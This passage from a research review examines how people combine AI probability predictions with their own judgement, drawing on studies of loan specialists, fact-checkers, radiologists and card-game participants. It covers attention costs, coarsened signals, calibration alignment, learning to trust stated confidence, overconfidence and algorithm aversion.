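| First | 56% | 12% |
| Second | 18% | 18% |
| Third | 62% | 100% |

The second clue was useless. Combining the other two correctly would give the right answer 80% of the time, and using only the first would give it 72% of the time. Participants were right 64% of the time with 5 seconds, 62% with 3 seconds and 52% with 1 second. They used both the first and third clues when they had longer, but with 1 second they relied almost entirely on the first, much like someone using the best-cue rule.

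Lindig-León and colleagues compared several models with these choices. In the simplest model of limited capacity, people make the best decisions they can, but their choices can carry only a limited number of bits of information about the panel. Tightening this limit made the model's choices noisier, as expected, but it weakened the influence of both useful clues together rather than producing a rule that used only one.

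They then tried a model in which each clue passes through its own limited channel before a further limit applies to the choice. In this model, a general loss of capacity was enough to make the third clue drop out, even though all three channels started out alike. The first clue remained because it was more useful for the choice. This model predicted participants' choices better than the others did, but only modestly better than the simple version.

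So limited capacity can turn careful weighing into something close to a heuristic, without anyone choosing that heuristic. But Lindig-León and colleagues also had to assume that people process the clues separately, and they added that assumption after the simpler model had failed. The result needs repeating, because the study had only 16 participants and accuracy was not far above 50% in the fastest condition. The researchers also point out that their model describes which choices people make, not the mental steps behind them.

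### Applying a capacity limit to an AI's probability

A limit of this kind can be applied to the four-case example, where a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and the threshold is 0.2. The AI's probability takes the place of the panel of symbols. In the simple version of the model, the person gives each option a score:

score = overall frequency of the option × 2^(−expected loss / price per bit).

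People then choose each option with a probability proportional to its score. The overall frequency, which is how often they choose that option across all cases, acts as a habit. The attention cost applies to how closely their choices follow the AI's number, whereas Gans's applies to how much the number reveals about the outcome.

| Price per bit | Acts at 0.1 | Acts at 0.3 | Acts at 0.6 and 0.9 | Average loss |
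|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 99% | 100% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.525 |

As the cost of attention rises, people first become inconsistent and then ignore the AI altogether. This one cost therefore produces two of the failures that Gans mentions, and a deadline could produce both by raising it. The odd result about infallible tools also disappears. At a cost of 0.6 in the earlier example, people would follow an infallible AI, and so be right, 76% of the time. They would follow tool A 72% of the time and be right in 67% of cases, so the better tool leads to better decisions.

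Letting people simplify a signal as they like fixes the all-or-nothing choice in Gans's model, but it removes Gans's main result. A more informative AI is then never worse for them, and developers no longer have a reason to train a less informative one. The all-or-nothing restriction both makes the less informative tool attractive and prevents heuristics and inconsistency from appearing in the model.

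The flexible model also can't produce the most damaging mistakes. The average loss in the table never rises above 0.525, because anyone doing worse could save effort and make better decisions by always acting. Using a cutoff of 0.5 leads to the same average loss as ignoring the AI in this example, and a larger one in others, so someone using their attention optimally wouldn't spend any on applying that cutoff. Saving attention can explain why people sort probabilities into a few categories, but not why they put the boundary in the wrong place.

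Both models assume that the user knows the best action for each probability without effort, so neither includes the effort of working out the threshold. It is plausible that this also takes effort, and that people use 0.5 because it comes to mind first. Gans suggests that building preferences into an AI could spare users the calculation.

Radiologists' use of AI is also hard to explain with the version that has separate channels. If the AI's number and a radiologist's own reading are two clues, a radiologist with limited capacity should keep the more useful one. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet they gave it far less weight than their own reading. The model might still explain this, because radiologists have to examine the X-ray anyway, and once they have, the AI is useful only for what they missed.

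### When the costly part is one's own evidence

People could also make worse decisions with an AI because it discourages them from looking for evidence themselves. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyse this possibility. In their main model, the AI's advice takes no effort to get and people understand it perfectly, but further evidence takes effort to gather, so people gather only as much as they find worthwhile. The paper examines whether the final decisions get better or worse, without counting the effort saved as a benefit.

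Chen and colleagues prove that when only two states of the world matter, such as "disease" and "no disease", advice never makes decisions worse on average, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. Their proof holds for a broad class of attention costs that includes mutual information, and it extends an earlier result by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt. With three or more states, advice can make decisions worse.

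One of their examples has three kinds of patient. Treatment has a benefit of 1 for the 30% with a mild condition and 3 for the 10% with a severe one, but a harm of 3 for the remaining 60%. A doctor can run tests, with a penalty of about 0.69 per bit of information. Without an AI, the best plan is to do some testing and treat about 44% of the mild cases, 86% of the severe ones and 1% of the patients it would harm, which gives an average benefit of about 0.36.

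Now suppose that an AI identifies every severe case, and the doctor treats those patients. Treatment would slightly help one third of the others and harm two thirds, but telling them apart is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops testing and treats none of them. The average benefit to patients falls to 0.30, but the doctor is still better off because of the effort saved.

This is the best attention-based account of how accurate advice can do harm, and it doesn't assume that people reason badly. It could apply to radiologists, who look for many conditions in one X-ray and might neglect some of them when an AI draws attention to others. The theorem about two states also concerns the average over all of an AI's predictions, so it doesn't rule out that the uncertain predictions, taken alone, do harm.

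But if the cost of attention were the common cause, people would gather less evidence of their own. The radiologists showed no sign of this, and they slowed down slightly when they saw the AI's predictions. The fact-checkers put in less effort, but their own evidence was hardly worse.

When Chen and colleagues add the effort of interpreting the AI's advice to this framework, they find that reducing that effort can make the final decisions worse.

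### Paying for more attention

If people use probabilities badly because attention takes effort, a larger reward for accuracy should make them attend more and decide better. The bonus in the radiology experiment provides a rough test. Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates closer to it, by 0.033 on the probability scale for those without the bonus and 0.054 for those who could earn it. The AI's effect on their accuracy was practically the same in both groups.

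This fits the idea that the bonus made radiologists pay more attention to the AI but they still counted shared evidence twice. The evidence is weak, though. A joint test of all the bonus's effects on how close radiologists' estimates were to the AI's found no significant effect, and the incentive was small. If the lottery that decided the $120 bonus used a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, reducing the average squared error by 0.01 would have added only $1.20 to a radiologist's expected earnings.

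Double counting can do harm even when attention takes no effort. In the model by Amin and colleagues, no one saves effort by ignoring or simplifying the AI's signal. People who neglect the overlap between their evidence and the AI's always benefit from the AI if the overlap is small. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes them worse off, and only a sufficiently capable one adds enough new information to make up for the double counting.

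Limited attention could still explain double counting if working out the overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own takes too much effort. A radiologist would have to ask which features of the X-ray the AI had probably used, and how its number would have differed without them. That is far more demanding than reading a probability, so attention seems more likely to run out there. An experiment could test this by telling some participants exactly what the AI adds to their own evidence. If their errors disappeared, the effort of working out the overlap would be a plausible cause, although the participants might instead never have realised that there was an overlap.

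## Whether simpler signals improve decisions

If people decide badly because a number takes too much effort to use, showing them a category instead should help, even though it contains less information. This is a useful test because someone who used every probability correctly and without effort would never decide better with less detail. A coarsened signal is an AI prediction that the designer deliberately shows as one of a few categories. Such signals are already common. For example, some dental software shows disease risk in three colours, and some courts are given a defendant's risk as a score from 1 to 6.

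Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, worked out where to put the boundary between categories and found that a well-placed boundary improved loan specialists' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar simplification with fact-checkers and found no benefit.

### How merging predictions can correct a bias

Suppose a loan officer should approve an application if the applicant is more likely than not to repay. The AI's probability already accounts for everything the officer knows, so the officer should adopt it. Instead, the officer averages it with their own estimate. If their estimate is 30%, they approve only when the AI's probability is above 70%, and wrongly refuse applicants the AI puts between 50% and 70%.

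Now suppose the officer sees only whether the AI's probability is above or below 50%. If the AI's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, "above 50%" means 75% on average. The officer averages 75% with 30%, gets 52.5%, and approves. They can no longer single out applicants at 55% for refusal, because they see the same message for applicants at 95%. "Below 50%" means 25% on average, so the officer refuses those applicants, which is also right.

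The same message leads to worse decisions when an officer has a stronger opinion. An officer whose own estimate is 20% averages it with 75%, gets 47.5%, and refuses every applicant, including those the AI rates at 90%, whom the officer would have approved after seeing that number. The table assumes that the AI's probabilities are spread evenly whatever the officer's own estimate, which makes the best possible accuracy 75%.

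| Officer's own estimate | Approves if the AI's number is above | Accuracy with the number | Accuracy with "above or below 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | 71% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 50% |

Merging therefore helps only if few officers hold strong opinions that contradict the AI.

A different cut could help the officer at 20%. "Above 60%" means 80% on average, which is just enough to bring this officer to the point of approving. With a cut slightly above 60%, their accuracy would be about 74%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove more generally that a designer who knew a person's own estimate could always find a two-way split that beats the exact number, as long as the person weighs the evidence wrongly. The designer can start with a cut at the point where the person would change their decision if shown the exact number, which leaves their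 decisions the same, and then move it slightly towards the correct point. The person keeps following the message, so a few more of their decisions are right.

Designers usually don't know what each person thinks. In that case, Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend a cut at the AI-only boundary, the point where someone who had only the AI's prediction would change their decision. This is the ordinary action threshold applied to the AI's probability, so it is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 20% in the four-case example.

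Moving the cut away from the AI-only boundary changes the advice for the cases in between, and the new advice is wrong given the AI's evidence. It also changes who follows the advice. Raising the cut from 50% to 70%, for example, makes an "above" message more persuasive and a "below" message less persuasive. A move is worthwhile only if it persuades enough additional people to make up for the wrong advice. The best cut is therefore close to the AI-only boundary if a small move would change few people's minds and the people who follow the message have much the same evidence as those who don't.

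### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this on 149 people in the United States who had worked with loans for an average of 12 years. Each assessed 60 real applications to the lender Home Credit, ten for practice and ten under each of five conditions. For each application, they saw the size of the loan, the yearly repayment, the applicant's age, income and time in their job, and three credit scores. They then estimated the probability that the applicant would repay on time and approved or refused the loan. Each correct approval or refusal earned 10 cents, so the right threshold for approval was a 50% chance of repayment on time.

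The AI had learned from about 300,000 past applicants. It used everything the specialists could see and more, and the experimenters told them so.

| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Showing people the exact probability did not clearly improve their accuracy over having no AI. The 50% message raised accuracy by 4 percentage points over the exact probability, about a third of the gap between people's accuracy with the exact probability and the AI's. Adjusting for which applications each person received reduces the gain to 2.9 points. Both estimates are statistically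 significant, but the true effect could be less than one point.

The decisions fit the theory. Specialists who saw the exact probability gave their own view too much weight. With the 50% message, specialists generally followed the AI when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and overrode it outside that range. Decisions improved mainly because specialists approved good applicants they would otherwise have refused.

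People also differed a lot in how they used the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist the cutoff that suited them best would add another 2.5 points. Of the specialists, 55% would keep the 50% cutoff, 30% would get a 70% cutoff and 15% would get a 30% cutoff. This is a model's prediction based on only ten decisions per person in each condition, so it needs a separate test.

### Three signals for fact-checkers

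In the second stage of their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested a "stoplight" that sorted the AI's probabilities into three groups, with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.68. Participants saw the group's average probability (24%, 57% or 81%) instead of a colour, so that the wording of a category couldn't influence them.

They judged 72.5% of statements correctly with these three signals and 72.3% with the full range of probabilities, a difference well within the margin of error. Simplifying the AI's output did not noticeably improve or worsen their decisions.

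This was predictable from the first stage, because the curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability is roughly convex, like a shallow bowl. Suppose a designer merges equal numbers of statements rated 0.24 and 0.81 and shows their average, 0.525, for all of them. People who see the separate ratings are right 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. People who see 0.525 are right only about 63% of the time. On a convex curve, the average height of two points is never below the curve's height midway between them, so merging can't raise accuracy.

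Merging signals barely lowers accuracy where the curve is nearly straight. People are right 62% of the time at 0.50 and 67% at 0.65, an average of 64.5%, and about 64% of the time at the midpoint, 0.575. The fact-checkers' curve is close to three straight pieces, which is why three signals did about as well as the full range.

This reasoning assumes that people do equally well with a 57% whether it is one exact prediction or the average of several. The assumption can fail when the person and the AI have the same information. In an extreme case described by Agarwal and colleagues, the person knows everything the AI knows. That person can only guess when the AI's exact prediction is 50%, but is always right when "50%" stands for a mixture of certainly true and certainly false statements, because they already know which is which. The loan specialists shared much of their information with the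 AI, so a curve measured with exact numbers might not predict how they would respond to categories.

### Whether the human has something to add

The most important difference between the two experiments is whether participants had private information. The fact-checkers could add evidence from web searches, whereas the loan specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out that a two-way signal, like the one in the loan experiment, would be best if the aim were to make people follow the AI rather than to make them accurate. The signal in the loan experiment made the specialists more accurate by getting them to follow the AI more often, but fact-checkers who followed it more often would have given up useful evidence of their own on uncertain statements.

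A person with private information also needs to know how far the AI's probability is from the threshold. In the earlier example of a quick medical test, someone who remembered only "above 0.2" could not use the test result. Braghieri (2026) likewise finds in *Paternalistic Information Design* that coarser information sometimes improves decisions and sometimes rules out the best outcome. The paper's applications are medical reports and AI-assisted lending.

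The experiments also differ in that one involved professionals and the other involved members of the public, and a yes-or-no message is simpler than three percentages. An experiment could isolate the effect of private information by giving some loan officers an interview with the applicant that the AI hasn't seen, and showing half of them the exact probability and half the 50% message. In July 2025, Dreyfuss and Hoong were running experiments with this kind of private information.

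As AI improves, more tasks may resemble the loan experiment. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, correctly judges 86.4% of the fact-checking statements on its own when it can search the web. They predict that the best division of work between this model and people would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. In such tasks, if the law or company policy still required a person to make the final decision, a plain recommendation would leave out little information that the person could use.

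### Changing the number instead of removing it

Another proposal keeps the number but adjusts it for the way people distort probabilities. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, base theirs on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The usual formula is

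w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the person's decision, and γ is 1 for someone who doesn't distort probabilities. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, 10% counts as about 17% and 90% as about 79%. The proposed system reverses this distortion. It displays an 80% chance as roughly 90%, which people should then treat as 80%.

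Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people who considered whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 who considered whether to approve loan applications. Each person saw 20 cases and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to cancel or approve. Their ratings followed the predictions more closely when the system calibrated the probabilities and then adjusted them than when it only calibrated them. Calibration alone made almost no difference compared with the neural network's raw output. Participants said they trusted all these versions about equally.

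A closer match between ratings and predictions doesn't mean better decisions, though. The adjustment pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 100%, which makes the cases look more different from one another. Someone who gives noisy ratings will then follow the numbers more closely without getting better at deciding when to cancel. Nizri and colleagues didn't measure whether people chose correctly, but the approach may still improve decisions. They cite an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerating an AI's confidence made people's final answers more accurate.

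The more basic objection is that the displayed number is no longer calibrated, since only about 80% of the cases shown as 90% turn out positive. This misleads anyone who takes the number at face value, and it does the most harm to people with private information. If the true probability is 80% and both kinds of error are equally bad, contrary evidence justifies overriding the AI when its likelihood ratio is below 1/4. Someone who believes the displayed 90% will wait for a ratio below 1/9. The approximate formula that Nizri and colleagues give for the adjustment changes high probabilities even more, and would turn a 90% chance into more than 99%.

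People distort probabilities by different amounts, so exaggerating an AI's probabilities to offset an assumed distortion won't cancel out everyone's error. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the benefit may wear off if people learn that the numbers aren't calibrated. A coarsened signal such as "above 50%" doesn't have this problem, because it is true however the reader interprets it, and the designer can also state how often such cases turn out positive.

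Calibrated probabilities might not always be best for training people. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that an AI with miscalibrated probabilities can help people make their own probabilities more accurate.

### Less effort or better weighting?

The 50% message may have helped in the loan experiment because it was easier to use than a probability. Or it may have helped because it merged predictions, which made their bias harmless. The averaging officer in the example made better decisions for that second reason, without saving any effort. The message would help under either explanation, so the gain alone doesn't show that effort was the problem.

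Specialists who saw the AI's yes-or-no message were right 74% of the time. Copying the message would have required no calculation and made them right 82% of the time. They fell 8 points short of the AI with this message and 12 points short with its probability, so the effort of using a probability can explain at most 4 of the 12 points. Even those 4 points are hard to attribute to effort, because anyone who saw the probability could have produced the same yes-or-no signal by checking whether it was above 50%.

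Most of the specialists also applied the right threshold, approving loans when they put the probability of repayment above 50% and refusing them when they put it below. Their errors came from how they estimated that probability, not from random slips in applying the threshold. However, stating a probability just before deciding may have made them more consistent than usual.

The messages with cuts at 30% and 70% were as easy to read as the one at 50%, yet neither led to better decisions than the exact probability did, so simplicity alone isn't enough. Lower effort may still have helped, because these messages also removed more useful information than the 50% message did, and that loss could have cancelled the benefit.

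A separate puzzle provides better evidence for the weighting explanation. The specialists judged whether a bicycle was defective after hearing the verdict of a human inspector in one version and of an equally reliable AI in the other. Those who gave the AI's verdict less weight gained more from AI assistance in the loan task, as we would expect if the message corrected automation neglect. But one puzzle measures a bias only roughly, and some other differences are harder to explain. For example, the 50% message raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points compared with no AI, but women's by only 2.6.

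The decision times give the effort explanation some support. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% message, about 3 seconds or 7% less than with the exact probability. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the study was not designed to detect differences in time. The shorter times suggest that the message saved a little effort, but not that saving effort improved the decisions. People might also finish sooner because a plain "yes" gives them less to question.

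The fact-checkers took as long with three signals as with the full range, to within about a second. This is weaker evidence than it seems that effort had no effect, because they still had to interpret a percentage and spent much of their time looking things up.

When specialists could choose their assistance for two final decisions, 69 chose the probability, 45 chose a simpler yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose the message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of the 10-cent bonus for it, compared with 2.4 cents for the probability. An extra 4 points of accuracy is worth only 0.4 cents per decision, so they may have been paying partly for convenience or overestimating how much the message would help. The answers are also hard to trust, because even people who chose the probability were willing, on average, to pay more for the message than for the probability.

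A better test would show some people both the probability and the message, for example "63%, which is above 50%". They wouldn't have to make the comparison themselves, but they could still see that 63% is modest. If the message helps by saving effort, they should do as well as people who see only the message. If it helps by hiding the difference between weak and strong predictions, they should do no better than people who see only the number.

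## Explanations that need neither shortcuts nor haste

The loan specialists who saw an AI's exact probability gave their own view too much weight. People can make that mistake consistently, without rushing or rounding the probability, so shortcuts, inconsistency and haste are not the only possible causes. People may not know how reliable the AI's number is or how it relates to their own opinion. They may also overrate their own judgement or distrust the AI.

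### Two calibrated opinions can be hard to combine

Suppose an AI gives each patient a 40% or 60% chance of having a disease, and a doctor, before seeing this number, puts the chance at 45% or 55%. The four combinations are equally common, and missing the disease is as bad as treating a healthy patient. The table gives the share of patients who have the disease at two invented hospitals.

| AI's probability | Doctor's own estimate | First hospital | Second hospital |
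|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 10% | 60% |
| 40% | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| 60% | 45% | 80% | 30% |
| 60% | 55% | 40% | 90% |

At both hospitals, the AI and the doctor are each perfectly calibrated. Following the AI alone is right for 60% of patients, and following the doctor alone is right for 55%. But this isn't enough to determine how to combine their probabilities. At the first hospital, treating whenever either probability is above 50% is right for 70% of patients, while treating only when both are above 50% is right for 45%, which is worse than following the doctor alone. At the second hospital, these percentages are reversed.

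Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate party, unless it almost always defers to the same one. This doesn't contradict Bayes' rule, which requires knowing what the doctor's evidence adds once the AI's number is known, information that calibration doesn't supply.

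Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, examine why people may never find the best rule. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act as either the AI's confidence or their own rises. The best rule at the first hospital violates this assumption. It is to treat patients whom only the AI or only the doctor puts above 50%, but not those whom both do, and it is right for 75% of patients. A doctor who is rational in this sense can be right for at most 70%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such situations exist even when the AI's number is the true probability given all the information the AI has.

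The difficulty disappears if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's. Alignment means that if both numbers are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event is at least as common in the first group. A designer can achieve this by recalibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. At the first hospital, the AI would then show 10% or 80% for patients the doctor puts at 45%, and 70% or 40% for the others. By following it, the doctor could make the right decision for 75% of patients. But the AI would need to know the doctor's opinion first.

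"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. A doctor who kept records of the four groups could find the best rule, even if it looked odd, and following it would be rational in the ordinary sense.

The explanation also has a more serious limit. A rational person could follow the AI whenever its number is above the action threshold. Misalignment can't make people's best available rule worse than the AI alone, so it explains a failure to improve on the AI better than it explains why so many radiologists did worse than the AI whose predictions they could see.

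### A card game with a calibrated AI

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, tested whether alignment affects people's decisions. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from it, and gave the probability that the card was red. They then saw an AI's probability and could revise both answers. In each of the 24 rounds, they won or lost a point, worth 12 pence.

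The AI was perfectly calibrated. For each number it gave, half of the piles contained more red cards than the number implied, and half contained fewer by the same amount. Participants didn't know this. The experimenters told them that the AI saw every card but might be inaccurate because of unknown errors.

Three groups had the same AI but saw different samples of cards. In the least aligned group, the experimenters biased the sample towards the AI's number. If a pile had fewer red cards than that number implied, each red card was four times as likely as each black card to appear. As a result, among piles with the same AI number, those with fewer red cards tended to look redder. A second group saw samples biased away from the AI's number, and a third saw unbiased samples. A fourth group saw samples biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the experimenters had used data from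 another 302 people to recalibrate its AI for each level of participants' own confidence.

| Cards shown | Participants | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's number | 102 | 0.20 |
| Biased away from it | 100 | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | 99 | 0.06 |
| Biased towards it, AI recalibrated | 100 | 0.12 |

The alignment error is how much the chance of red falls where alignment requires it to stay the same or rise. At the first hospital it is 0.40, because the share of patients with the disease falls from 80% to 40% when the doctor's estimate rises and the AI's stays at 60%.

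The experimenters counted a guess as right if it named the pile's more common colour. People in the two better-aligned groups corrected a wrong first guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group, but kept a right one 1 or 2 points less often. Recalibration raised both rates by about 2 points, although the evidence that it helped people correct wrong guesses was weak.

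The theory doesn't explain the 15-point difference well, even though the difference looks like strong support for it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated the best accuracy that a rational person, in their sense, could have reached in each group. It was almost the same in all the groups, while people's actual accuracy differed more. So the limit that misalignment places on a rational person did not hold the least aligned group back.

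The biased samples also changed how much the AI could help. Suppose a pile is 54% red and the AI estimates 46%. In the least aligned group, the participant sees too few red cards and guesses black. The AI's estimate also favors black, so it can't correct the mistake. The AI and the first guess disagreed less in that group. The recalibrated group is a fairer comparison because its participants saw the same kind of cards, and its gain was only 2 points.

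Misalignment resembles the radiologists' double counting, since in both cases the person doesn't know what their own opinion adds to the AI's. Better reasoning would fix double counting, but even people who reason sensibly can make poor decisions with a misaligned AI. Researchers could separate misalignment from the three psychological explanations by using tasks in which the AI and the person are well aligned. Losses from shortcuts, inconsistency and haste should persist in those tasks.

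### How much experience the best rule takes

A person may also need many cases to find the best rule. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures this by regret, the total loss over a series of decisions from not knowing the best rule at the start.

Suppose that a person has four levels of confidence and the AI gives ten different probabilities. Without alignment, the person has to learn the right decision for each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need only four cutoffs on the AI's number, one for each level of their own confidence. More generally, let H be the number of levels of the person's confidence, B the number of values the AI gives and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

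√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to the order of

√(H × T × log T).

B has dropped out of the second expression, so an AI that gives finer probabilities need not take longer to learn.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and from an earlier study in which people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes. Alignment was never perfect, but the methods that assumed it learned faster than one that didn't in every group and task except the income task. Because the learners were computer programs, the result shows how hard the problem is but not how people solve it.

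The theory also assumes that the learner sees the true outcome after every decision. Users who see the outcome only if they act, like the bank that refuses a payment, would presumably learn more slowly, and giving them more time per case would not help.

### Learning what a stated confidence means

Even people with no opinion of their own have to work out how far to believe an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how 200 people did this. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions.

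| AI's stated confidence | Best rule | Accuracy in first ten rounds | Accuracy in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

The "standard" AI was not calibrated. From the distributions the experimenters used, we can calculate that it was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60%. Someone who believed it whenever it stated more than 50% would have been right about 97% of the time from the first round. People were right 62% of the time at first, perhaps because they also relied on what they thought they had seen in the dots.

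In the overconfident condition, participants would have been right only about 75% of the time if they had used a fixed cutoff of 50%. They reached 87%, so many of them must have moved their cutoff. People can evidently abandon the coarse "more likely than not" heuristic, at least when they learn the answer immediately after every decision.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation:

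log(perceived odds that the AI is right) = b + w × log(odds implied by its stated confidence).

b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to its stated confidence. Someone who takes the numbers literally has a b of 0 and a w of 1. In the model, after each round people compare what happened with what they expected and adjust both values in proportion to the error. At the start, the average estimates were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A person with those values would treat a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 10% as about 29%.

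People's starting sensitivity varied widely, so they interpreted the same number differently. A person who is still learning will also treat the same number differently in round 5 and round 45. Researchers could mistake either pattern for inconsistent use. But learning should steadily improve decisions, while true inconsistency should remain when the same person sees the same case again after learning has ended.

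In the reversed condition, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. Their estimated sensitivity had fallen to about zero. They had stopped using the AI's confidence instead of learning to read it backwards. People can therefore ignore a highly informative signal because it is badly designed.

The fact-checkers knew that the AI was calibrated and got feedback, so ignorance of what the numbers mean can't explain their errors. It more plausibly explains the errors of the radiologists, whose AI probably gave numbers that were too high. If ignorance is the cause, feedback on outcomes or a credible explanation of the numbers should improve decisions even when the display and the time limit stay the same.

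### Misjudging one's own ability

People who understand exactly what the AI's probability means can still misuse it if they misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose a person is 80% sure of an answer but is right only 60% of the time when they feel that sure. The AI gives the opposite answer a 75% chance. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the two sources of evidence are independent, the AI's answer has a 67% chance of being right. But the person applies Bayes' rule correctly to their inflated confidence, weighing odds of 4 to 1 for their own answer against 3 to 1 for the AI's. They conclude that their own answer is 57% likely to be right and keep it.

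Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how such beliefs affect what people gain from an AI. They asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's probability. The experimenters told them that the AI was calibrated, and better than the average person but worse than the best. Participants got no feedback.

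Time pressure played almost no part. There was a limit of 60 seconds per photograph, but people reached it in only 0.23% of cases.

The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Seeing its probabilities raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%, but 68% of those who saw them still did worse than they would have by copying the AI. Without its help, about 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points.

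Caplin and colleagues call a person calibrated if their average confidence matches their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more from the AI, a fifth of the average gain. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. As expected, more confident people lost more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost more when it was wrong.

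People's calibration was not randomly assigned, so some other trait could explain the result. General intelligence is an unlikely explanation, because adjusting for reasoning-test scores barely changed the result. Calibration also made no clear difference to people who never saw the AI, which suggests it matters specifically for using advice. But an extra 1.4 points is modest when two thirds of participants did worse than the AI, so misjudging oneself is probably one cause among several.

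Gans suggests treating such differences in calibration as differences in how much effort attention takes, but that doesn't fit the direction of the errors. In Gans's model, people for whom attention takes a lot of effort ignore the AI, whereas people with too little confidence in themselves follow it too often.

If self-assessment is part of the problem, training might help, but showing people a calibrated AI may not. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and showed them either calibrated probabilities, more cautious probabilities or yes-or-no predictions, and were then tested without it. Only the cautious version made people's own probabilities better calibrated. At first, almost half of participants' answers were at most 10% or at least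 90%, and this fell to under 40% among those who had seen the cautious probabilities. They seem mostly to have become more cautious in general, since they improved no more than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

Researchers could test overconfidence more directly by telling some people how often they are right at each level of confidence, while leaving the AI's display unchanged. If those people then stopped overriding good predictions, overconfidence would be a better explanation than haste or random slips. Researchers would still need to compare weak opinions with strong ones to distinguish overconfidence from people rounding their own judgement.

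### Distrust and blame

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. According to *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), people in that research who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred their own, less accurate forecasts. Even a calibrated AI makes mistakes, so anyone who reacts this way will eventually turn against it.

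Other researchers have found the opposite. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* describes "algorithm appreciation", a tendency for people with little experience of AI to trust automation more than they trust other people. A good test is to give people the same advice but vary who it is said to come from, since someone who only rounds probabilities or decides in a hurry should treat it the same way regardless of the source. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from a person. They followed both equally, and were more likely to follow either when it was right.

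Distrust is also a weak explanation for the radiologists' behaviour, because few of them said they distrusted the AI. A general aversion to algorithms doesn't fit the evidence, although the loan specialists' answers to the bicycle puzzle suggest that some people discount advice because it comes from a machine.

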